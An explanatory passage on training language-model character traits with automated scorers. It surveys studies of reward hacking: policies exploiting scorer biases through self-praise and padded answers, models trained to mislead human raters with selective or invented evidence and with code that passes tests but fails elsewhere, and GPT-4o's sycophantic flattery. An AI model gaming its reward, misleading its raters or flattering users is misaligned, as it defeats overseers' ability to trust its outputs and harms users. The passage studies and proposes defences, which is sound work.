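The gap matters most for the rise from 0.406 to 0.607. The seven-trait evaluation used new conversations, but they came from the same generator as the training data and had the same kind of criteria. If the same grader marked both, the policy could have gained points by learning to produce the kinds of responses that grader scored highly. The 53 other evaluations are stronger evidence because they used different tasks and grading methods. Biases shared with the training grader could still have raised the policy's scores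 on them, but shared biases alone seem unlikely to explain a large drop in cheating on code.

The study also had no model trained on human trait scores. It shows that adding trait rewards was better than adding none, but a human-scored version might have reached 0.55 or 0.70 on the same evaluation. To find out, researchers would need at least three models with the same starting point:

| Model | Who scores the trait conversations | What the comparison would show |
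|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nobody | The level without trait training |
| Human-scored | People score a sample, and a reward model learns from it | What human trait scores add |
| Automated | A model scores the same sample, and a reward model learns from it | What replacing people changes |

People would then need to score the three models' responses to new prompts, trait by trait, without knowing which model wrote each one. A fourth model could be trained with live automated scoring, but it would differ from the human-scored model in both the scorer and the training method, which would complicate a direct comparison. A small project could afford the human-scored version, since rating 10,000 responses would cost roughly $9,300, as estimated earlier.

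### Training on pairs that nobody scored

Automated training for traits doesn't always need a scorer. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch et al., 2025) built preference pairs based on which model wrote each response. It used a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, such as humorous, loving or deliberately misaligned. A larger teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, read the constitution and answered prompts in character, while the student model answered the same prompts without the constitution. The student then trained on these pairs through DPO, with the teacher's response always treated as the preferred one.

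Always treating the teacher's response as the preferred one avoids scoring errors such as position bias and leniency, but it assumes that this response always shows the trait better. If the teacher misinterprets the constitution, the mistake goes straight into the training data. Because the two responses come from different models, they also differ in ways unrelated to the trait. A student could learn the teacher's common phrases along with its humour, since nothing in the pairs would show which was intended.

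The students then wrote 10,000 reflections on their own character and 2,000 conversations with copies of themselves, and trained on those as well. This second stage helped the personas last. To test this, the researchers had the trained model continue after an ordinary first response from the original model, and a classifier tried to identify the persona from the continuation. The classifier's F1 score rose from 0.79 after the first stage to 0.95 after both for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

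Most of the other evidence also comes from models. In 89% of comparisons, GLM 4.5 Air judged the fully trained Llama's responses more coherent than those of the original model with a persona prompt. But GLM was also the teacher, so it may have been recognizing its own style. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models to evaluate the results risks bias and circularity, and that human raters and other judges would strengthen the findings.

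The results are less favorable on a benchmark with fixed answers. The "flourishing" persona is supposed to tell hard truths and put humanity's wellbeing first. After researchers trained the models for this persona, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common false beliefs, fell from 54.7% to 47.9%. Llama's fell from 45.9% to 42.9%, and Gemma 3 4B's barely changed. Training for the misaligned persona lowered all three models' scores by at least eight points, so this kind of training can make a model less truthful.

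The flourishing persona itself may not have caused the drop. Qwen's score fell just as far with the loving persona, and both personas raised its score on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, by more than ten points. Fine-tuning may therefore have changed how it handles multiple-choice tests in general. Still, the flourishing models showed no gain in truthfulness on this benchmark, although a classifier could reliably recognize their persona. A model can learn to sound candid without becoming more accurate, and a judge that scores only candour would still give it top scores.

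## What happens when a model is trained to please its automated scorer?

A scorer can agree well with people on a fixed set of existing responses and still make a poor reward, because reinforcement learning produces new responses and reinforces whichever score highest. In effect, it searches for responses that the scorer overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured reward rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure.

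### Which errors a policy can exploit

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split an automated score into three parts:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the true quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $B$ is the scorer's bias toward certain response features, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. In reward hacking, training raises the average of $B$ while the average of $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ stays flat or falls.

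Random noise in the scores slows training but averages out, while bias pushes the policy in a consistent direction because the same feature earns the same bonus every time. Setting the scorer's temperature to zero doesn't help, because it makes the scorer's mistakes as repeatable as the rest of its output.

Some biases are harmless. Most of the training experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to one prompt and compares each reward $R_i$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

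$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update favours a response. A bonus that every response receives cancels out, so the policy can exploit a scorer's bias only if it affects some of the policy's responses more than others.

A small bias of this kind can take over. The RLHF objective with a penalty for drifting from the reference model has an exact solution:

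$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

Suppose the scorer correctly gives 0.6 to 99% of the reference model's responses but gives 0.9 to the other 1%, which deserve 0.4. With $\tau = 0.05$, the overrated responses become $e^{0.3/0.05} \approx 403$ times more common relative to the others, and their share grows from 1% to about 80%. The average score rises from 0.60 to 0.84, while the average deserved score falls from 0.60 to 0.44. Doubling $\tau$ limits the share to 17%, but it also limits how much the policy can improve. A real run may stop well short of the exact solution, but the reward pushes the policy in the same direction.

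### Two scorers and a reference panel

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured this in real training. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in four separate runs, two on the medical prompts described earlier and two on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training scorer and the other used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. All other training settings were the same.

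The reference panel of three stronger models rescored some of the policy's responses during training. On responses written before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of criteria in both fields. The panel used the same rubrics as the training scorers, so any gap between their scores comes from how they applied the rubrics.

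Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the training scorer now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. They defined the exploitation rate as the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

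If the scorer newly credits 50 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 20 of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. A criterion that even one panel member accepts doesn't count as exploitation, so the measure is conservative if the panel's rejections are correct.

| Training scorer | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

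By the end of the medical run with the weak scorer, the panel rejected 65% of the policy's apparent new gains, up from 39%. The rise is better evidence of hacking than the starting figure, because some false credits would have appeared even if the policy had learned nothing. The policy writes a new response at each check, and an unreliable scorer will change its verdict on some criteria by mistake. For larger policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the rejected share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the pattern isn't limited to the smallest model.

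Training against the weak scorer helped at first. In the medical run, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak scorer's reward kept rising almost to the end. The pattern was similar on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians. The policy's score there rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong scorer, it reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. A team that tracked only the weak scorer's reward would have had no reason to stop at step 200 or 250.

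Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no panel. At each check, the policy writes responses with the rubric included in its instructions. The researchers then measure how probable those responses are for the same policy with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average}\big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(y) - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}(y)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The value is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write such responses without being given the rubric. Within each run, it correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Using this measure could save a small project many calls to expensive models. But it only tracks how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out.

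### How scorers give undeserved credit

The four runs produced 53,447 false credits, which fell into three groups of similar size. Suppose a rubric for a conversation about an invented turmeric trial requires the model to "retract the claim and explain how to look for real trials". A scorer could wrongly mark this criterion as met in any of these ways:

- **Partial credit (36.0% of cases).** The response retracts the claim but doesn't explain how to find real trials.
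- **Treating implied content as stated (34.6%).** The response expresses some doubt about the trial, and the scorer counts this as a retraction.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The response discusses the quality of research on supplements, and the scorer gives credit because the topic is right.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both scorers and changed little during training. The exact share of each type depends on how GPT-5.4 described the errors and how a smaller model sorted those descriptions.

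The scorers already had instructions to credit a criterion only if the response met every part of it. Partial credit was still the largest group, so repeating the instruction more firmly may not help much. Splitting a compound criterion in two seems more promising, because the scorer then judges each part on its own.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A scorer that applies a rubric perfectly will still reward the wrong responses if the rubric omits something important. Let $s$ be the training scorer's score, $c$ the score that a correct reading of the rubric would give, and $q$ the response's actual quality. The total error then has two parts:

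$$s - q = \underbrace{(s - c)}_{\text{scorer error}} + \underbrace{(c - q)}_{\text{rubric gap}}$$

A better scorer reduces only the first part. The panel's rubric scores are an estimate of $c$. To estimate $q$, Mahmoud and colleagues withheld the rubric and had the same three models compare responses from before and after training.

The two methods gave opposite results for the medical policy trained with the strong scorer. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. The panel also rated several qualities from 1 to 7, again without the rubric:

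| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| **Overall** | **4.91** | **3.89** |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded responses for including things, such as facts or disclaimers. Criteria of this kind made up 90.2% of the total weight, while criteria that check for errors or unwanted content made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

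When responses to a prompt met more of the "contains something" criteria, they tended to make more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. The error rate per claim was almost unrelated to these criteria, so the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly by making more claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether a more balanced rubric would prevent the problem.

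The comparison without a rubric wasn't neutral either, because the judges were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response, which favours the original model. Overall quality fell much less on HealthBench prompts, from 4.64 to 4.41. No physicians compared the responses, so it is unclear how strongly people would prefer the original model. The lower factual correctness rating is more worrying than the lower conciseness rating, since some patients might be happy to read a longer answer.

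Even when the judges had no rubric, they found a smaller drop in overall quality with the stronger scorer. In medicine, quality fell by about 2.3 points with the weak scorer and about 1 point with the strong one. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31 points.

A rubric can also reward the wrong thing outright. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested model-written rubrics on questions where the user demands a definite answer that the evidence doesn't support, so an honest response has to say so. A second model read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score well. The researchers counted a rubric as exploited if this answer claimed more than the evidence allowed but scored at least as high as an honest one. This happened in 8% to 26% of 150 cases, depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubrics.

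On 45 harder cases, rubrics based on a prepared list of permitted and prohibited claims were never exploited, while even the best model's rubrics failed 36% of the time. That comparison is somewhat circular, because the checker used the same lists. The measured exploitation rate also depended heavily on the checker, with three versions giving 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7% for the same rubrics, answers and scores. The study involved no reinforcement learning, but it shows that careful reading of a rubric doesn't guarantee a truthful response. Whoever defines a truthfulness criterion needs to decide what should happen when the truthful response is "the evidence doesn't settle this".

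### Which lessons apply to traits

Mahmoud and colleagues studied task rubrics, which list what a good medical or scientific answer should contain, whereas a trait such as corrigibility describes how a model behaves across many kinds of task. The exploitation rates they found therefore can't predict how often a policy would exploit a trait scorer, but the distinction between scorer error and rubric gaps still applies.

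The imbalance in the rubrics may matter even more for traits. Truthfulness depends largely on what a response avoids, such as false claims and invented sources, and these are harder to list than facts that should appear. Criteria that reward including something can also be easy to satisfy superficially. In the medical run with the strong scorer, the share of safety-disclaimer criteria that responses met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest increase of any category. If a trait rubric similarly rewarded admitting uncertainty or inviting correction, a policy could satisfy both criteria by ending every response with the same two sentences, even when it is confidently wrong.

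The same trait is also scored on many prompts. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rubric Dropout* that a trick that satisfies a generic criterion earns a reward on every prompt scored with that criterion. A trait with one fixed definition is an extreme case because it applies to the whole training set. Criteria written for each conversation, like those in OpenAI's study of fifteen traits, should make a single trick less useful, though they don't prevent scoring errors.

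A project that rates traits on a scale has no individual criteria to count, but it can compare the training scorer's gains with a reference panel's. If the scorer's average truthfulness score rises by 0.20 and the panel's rises by 0.05 on the same responses, the panel confirms only a quarter of the gain. Calculating this fraction separately for each trait matters because a large real gain in warmth could hide a false gain in truthfulness.

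### Experiments with a planted bias

In ordinary training, it is hard to know which bias a policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang and colleagues solved this by adding a known bias to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. One judge scored each response normally, and another checked for a chosen feature:

$$J_{\mathrm{biased}} = J_{\mathrm{normal}} + \alpha\, b$$

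Here $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. The four features were certain words, a fixed format, phrases that bless the user, and praise for the response itself. With two tasks and four features, there were eight runs.

The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. The researchers marked the start of hacking as the point when the biased reward had clearly diverged from the normal one and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses. The last column compares each model's score on a test related to its training task with the score of a model trained without the bonus.

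| Task | Rewarded feature | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio | Change in test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | −6.0 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | −6.0 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | −9.6 |
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 | −4.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | −3.0 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | −11.3 |

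The odds ratio measures whether a feature appeared more often in good responses than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. Suppose 20% of good responses and 10% of bad ones contain a certain word. The odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, so the ratio is 2.25. Within each task, features with lower ratios took longer to spread, probably because ordinary training makes a feature more common when it often appears in good responses, which gives the policy more chances to earn the bonus.

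Self-praise spread last but did the most damage. On the health test, the model trained with this bias scored 36.1, below the 47.4 of the model trained without a bonus and the 42.8 of the original model. A trial run of 300 steps would have ended before self-praise spread, so a short run without hacking doesn't prove that a longer one will be safe. In the two runs without hacking, the features may have appeared too rarely for the policy to learn them in time.

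Once the model had discovered a feature that the scorer favored, how quickly the feature spread depended on how easily the model could produce it. When simply asked to, Qwen3-4B used the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features. The format bias was also the only one that spread slowly once hacking had begun.

These biases are simpler than natural ones, because a response earns either the whole bonus or none of it. The normal judge also has biases, so its score is only a reference for true quality. But adding a known bonus lets the researchers attribute the damage to one bias, which was not possible with Mahmoud and colleagues' design. When Wang and colleagues repeated some runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, features with lower odds ratios still took longer to spread.

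Another automated judge may fail to detect the damage. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model, the instruction model that learned to praise itself scored 10.5, while the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the self-praising model's habits may have matched the preferences of the benchmark's judge. This is a good reason to include at least one test that isn't graded by a model.

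Comparing responses over time can also reveal hacking. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that looks for differences between early and late responses in the training logs. Across the six runs, the better of its two versions estimated when hacking began to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking entirely in three runs. Self-praise that might seem harmless in one response is easier to notice as a pattern when hardly any responses contained it 200 steps earlier.

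Developers may be able to anticipate some reward hacking before training starts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that the flaw a policy exploits first depends on how often the starting policy produces responses that exploit it and how often the scorer wrongly accepts them.

### Changing the rubric at every step

Rubric Dropout tries to make a reward harder to exploit by changing which criteria count. At each training step, Yang and colleagues leave out a random selection of a prompt's criteria and calculate the reward from the rest:

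$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j m_j\, w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j m_j\, w_j}$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if criterion $j$ counts at that step and 0 if it doesn't, while $c_j$ and $w_j$ are the criterion's verdict and weight, as in the earlier rubric formula. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion no longer earns a reward every time, but a response that is better in many ways still scores well. The method needs no extra scoring calls.

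Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the scorer. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded responses to a separate set of test prompts. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the largest medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. This supports the Scale AI result with newer models and a different reference judge, though the two studies aren't fully independent because both used GPT-4o-mini and the same collection of rubrics.

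The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600, after hacking had set in:

| Model and field | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

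Dropout helped in 11 of 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other. The medical gains are less certain, though, because a repeat of the 4B medical run with 50% dropout scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than training without dropout. Two runs with the same settings can therefore differ by as much as the largest medical gain. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the 8B science model are more convincing, although each comes from a single run.

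Dropping too many criteria can hurt performance. With about 60% dropped, the 8B medical model scored 27.7, slightly below the run without dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria whose scores varied most between responses did worse still, at 27.0. This weighting may have put more pressure on criteria that the policy was already learning to game.

Dropout also works less well if several criteria repeat the same requirement. If three criteria all ask for a clear structure and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$ of the time, so a trick that satisfies them is usually still rewarded. Dropping them as a block raises this to 50%. Yang and colleagues report that block dropout added between 0.8 and 2.8 points to the stronger judge's score. The 2.8-point gain comes from the later of two pairs of 4B medical runs. In the earlier pair, ordinary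 dropout did better by 1.1 points.

Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. The 8B medical model peaked at 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with 50% dropout, so stopping at the peak without dropout would have worked nearly as well. The gap was a little larger in science, where the peaks were 67.5 and 69.8. Dropout may still be useful when a team can't regularly check the model with a stronger judge and doesn't know when to stop training.

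The method suits long rubrics better than short lists of traits. The medical rubrics averaged about 30 criteria, and Yang and colleagues always kept at least three. Under that rule, a project that scored only truthfulness, corrigibility and warmth couldn't drop any of them. A project with several criteria for each trait could drop some from each and still keep every trait in the reward, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

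### Can a policy also fool human raters?

Human raters do not guarantee protection, because they can also approve a convincing but wrong answer. In the best-known experiment on this, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then had up to three minutes to judge whether an answer was correct, and up to ten for a program. The researchers already knew which outputs were correct.

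After training, people approved more of the outputs, although correctness had barely improved:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | People's error rate before | People's error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, reward from judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming, reward from simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

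When the reward was based on judgments of similar answers, people's error rate was above the 50% expected from guessing, since each question had two possible answers. In particular, they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and the programming model wrote code that passed the evaluators' tests but failed on other inputs.

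Automated scorers supplied the rewards during training, and people judged the results. For questions, reward models trained on earlier human judgments supplied the reward. For programming, the reward depended on whether the code passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this because their evaluators usually wrote only a few simple tests. The reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people. The experiment therefore tested whether a policy that optimizes an imitation of human judgment also becomes better at misleading real people.

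In a later review, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the evidence for these results. In their view, the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to hack. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. The percentages in the table are therefore unreliable estimates of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The risk itself is real, and the reviewers don't dispute that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people.

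In practice, the risk with human raters also differs from the risk with an automated scorer. A policy trained on human feedback normally optimizes against a reward model, so it first learns to exploit that model's mistakes. Some of the resulting responses will look bad to people, so new human ratings can expose errors in a reward model or automated scorer, provided that people don't share those errors. This is much less likely to work if raters have only three minutes to check an answer against a passage of several thousand words. A project that relies on people to catch reward hacking needs to give them enough time to find mistakes. It should also include some responses already known to be right or wrong, so that it can measure how often raters catch the mistakes.

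## Why would a research project keep human raters?

A project may want people to do some of the scoring even if it has a cheap, fast automated scorer that agrees with people fairly well. Whether it should use them depends on what the scores are for. People are hard to replace in a study of how responses come across to readers, but easier to replace when a model can apply a trait's definition consistently. Human raters can also fail to provide what a project pays them for, such as their own opinion.

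### Traits that depend on how people react

Suppose a study claims that training made a model warmer. Warmth depends on how a response comes across to readers, so their ratings measure it directly, while an automated score only predicts those ratings. The prediction may be accurate, but researchers have to check it against human ratings, including ratings of the kind of response the model writes after training.

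One objection to keeping human raters is that ordinary raters aren't very good at judging traits. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared language models and crowdworkers with experts. On every component of empathic communication where the experts largely agreed with each other, the models matched the experts more closely than the crowdworkers did. The experts agreed most about clear, observable behaviour and less about subjective qualities.

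That is a strong argument for an automated scorer if a project wants to apply the experts' standard, but a weaker one if it wants to know whether users feel understood. A crowdworker who disagrees with an expert about whether a reply sounds caring may be careless, or may be accurately reporting a different reaction.

People's reactions to a response also vary, and a majority vote hides this. If 60% of people find one response warm and 95% find another warm, a vote will normally label both "warm". *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical analysis of what raters contribute, recommends keeping the percentage when raters provide evidence about a community's views. It also advises against using agreement between raters as a quality check in such cases, because the community's members may disagree.

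Three raters are too few to estimate what percentage of people would find a response warm. If 60% of the population finds it warm, a majority of three raters will still call it not warm about 35% of the time. With 100 raters, the margin of error is about ten points. A project that only needs a model's average warmth can spread its raters over many responses. In either case, the raters have to resemble the people the project wants to describe. HelpSteer2's raters all lived in the United States, so their ratings couldn't show how warm a response seems to readers in India.

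Truthfulness is different, because a claim is true or false however it comes across. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an automated grader that could search the web for evidence of factual errors. People independently checked the claims it extracted and agreed with it 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, the grader tended to have identified more real errors than the people had. Treating the human labels as correct would therefore have made the grader look worse than it was. But OpenAI had to inspect the disagreements manually to discover this, so a few people with time and good sources may be more useful for truthfulness than many people giving quick ratings.

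For corrigibility, a project can partly avoid the question of who should rate by testing what the model does. A response that thanks the user for a correction may sound corrigible to any rater, but the model may repeat the mistake in its next message. Checking that message gives better evidence than asking people how open to correction the first one seems.

### A check with different blind spots

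In a fully automated pipeline, related models may write the prompts, score the training responses and evaluate the trained policy. Models tend to give their own writing higher scores, and related models can share other errors. If the evaluator shares an error with the training scorer, it will score the policy higher for learning that error.

Suppose the scorer and the evaluator each miss a certain kind of false claim with probability $p$, and their mistakes have a correlation of $\rho$. If the scorer misses a claim, the chance that the evaluator also misses it is:

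$$P(\text{evaluator misses} \mid \text{scorer misses}) = p + \rho(1-p)$$

If the scorer and the evaluator each miss 20% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, the evaluator catches 80% of the false claims the scorer missed. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the evaluator's miss rate on those claims rises to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68, so it catches only 32%. Testing the evaluator on ordinary responses would not reveal this, because it still catches 80% of false claims overall. Training makes the shared errors more important, because the scorer rewards the false claims it misses.

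Checking a scorer with models from several companies may not help much. The three models in Mahmoud and colleagues' reference panel came from different companies, but agreed with one another far more often than with the experts. People share some biases with models, such as a preference for long or confident answers, so their mistakes aren't fully independent of the scorer's either. Human raters are still useful as a check if their mistakes are less correlated with the scorer's than another model's would be.

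This advantage disappears if raters secretly ask a model for the answer. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language processing, about crowdsourced writing tasks. Of the 100 who had run such tasks, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The true figure could be higher, because the other 56 may have missed it or never looked. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions.

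These figures are for written answers. Raters have less reason to use a model when clicking a number is already quick, although they might still use one for a difficult factual judgment. Cheating on ratings would also be harder to spot, because a rating has no writing style. An AI-like writing style and unusually fast work were the most common signs in the survey, each reported by 28 of the 44 researchers.

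The comparison would be weaker even if only some raters used models. Suppose an automated scorer overrates a certain kind of response by 0.4 points, while people who judge for themselves rate it correctly on average. If a third of the human raters instead submit scores from a model with the same bias, the average human rating will be about 0.13 points too high, and the scorer's bias will appear to be about 0.27 points instead of 0.4.

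The value of precautions is uncertain. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed the problem, 41 had expected it, and 31 of those had taken steps to prevent it. Most of the 31 used warnings or attention checks, and about a third disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues point out that a warning may give workers the idea. Raters the project knows and can supervise should be a safer source of independent scores than anonymous raters, though they may share the researchers' expectations.

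A project can also compromise its raters' independence by showing them the automated score. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. Suggestions from a language model made people more confident but not faster. People often adopted the suggestions, so researchers who used their labels to test a model would have measured much higher accuracy than with labels from people working alone. Asking for the rating before revealing the automated score avoids this problem.

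### Faults that nobody listed

Human raters can notice problems that their instructions don't mention, while an automated scorer normally judges only the criteria it was given. This matters in trait training because rewarding one trait can teach a habit that isn't part of anyone's definition of that trait.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how training for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality included a reward for playful, nerdy language that also tended to favour responses mentioning goblins or gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. No test failed, and a single mention of a creature in an answer could seem charming.

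People noticed first. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, which led OpenAI to investigate its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the investigation's staff to include them. When mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, a second analysis found that Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

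People found the cause with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which helped compare training responses with and without the words. The Nerdy reward stood out because it scored responses with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked. The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but the habit spread beyond it, and mentions increased during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI doesn't say whether a person or a model supplied the reward, so the case doesn't show that human scoring would have prevented the problem.

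Hiring raters wouldn't guarantee that somebody notices the pattern, either. A rater who scores a single response for playfulness might give it full marks for the goblin. The people who found the pattern had used the product repeatedly and could report something they hadn't been asked about. A project that wants raters to discover faults should therefore let them read many responses from the same model and give them somewhere to write comments.

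Models can contribute to discovery too. In the crowdsourcing survey, two researchers identified 26 themes in the written answers, and a language model given the same task found two more worth adding. It also produced many near-duplicates, which the researchers had to merge. A model that looks for unexpected patterns can be useful even if the scorer in the training loop only applies a rubric.

Anthropic's 2024 character training shows that people can discover how traits affect a model without rating the training data. Claude did all the ranking, but researchers still checked each trait's effects, and Anthropic describes constructing and adjusting the traits as "a relatively hands-on process". Many people found Claude 3 more engaging, but Anthropic says engagement wasn't the main goal. Popularity alone would be a poor guide because, according to Anthropic, an excessive desire to be engaging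 would itself be an undesirable trait.

The post includes neither an example of a fault the researchers caught nor the number of responses they read. Even so, such checks are plausibly needed, because companies use character training to make small changes in personality that, as Lambert notes, benchmarks often struggle to measure.

### What people got right and wrong about GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model had become sycophantic and that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Human judgment provided the best warning of the problem, although human feedback had also contributed to it.

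The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour more agreeable responses. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

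A weighted sum shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest response scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9:

| Weight of user feedback | Honest response | Flattering response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The two responses tie when user feedback has a third of the weight. Above that, training favours flattery even though neither score has changed. OpenAI hasn't published its weights and called its explanation an early assessment, so it is unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were to blame. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

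Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, including the automated ones, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users to compare it with the old one, and those users seemed to like it. However, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. These testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written guidelines for model behaviour and had spent a lot of time talking to the model.

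OpenAI had to choose between the measurements and the testers' impressions, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call". The deployment process had no specific test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had no measurement of the testers' concern to weigh against the others.

Accounts differ on how clearly the testers had identified the problem. OpenAI says staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag it, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Three of them said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.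 If they are right, the company had a more specific warning than its own account suggests.

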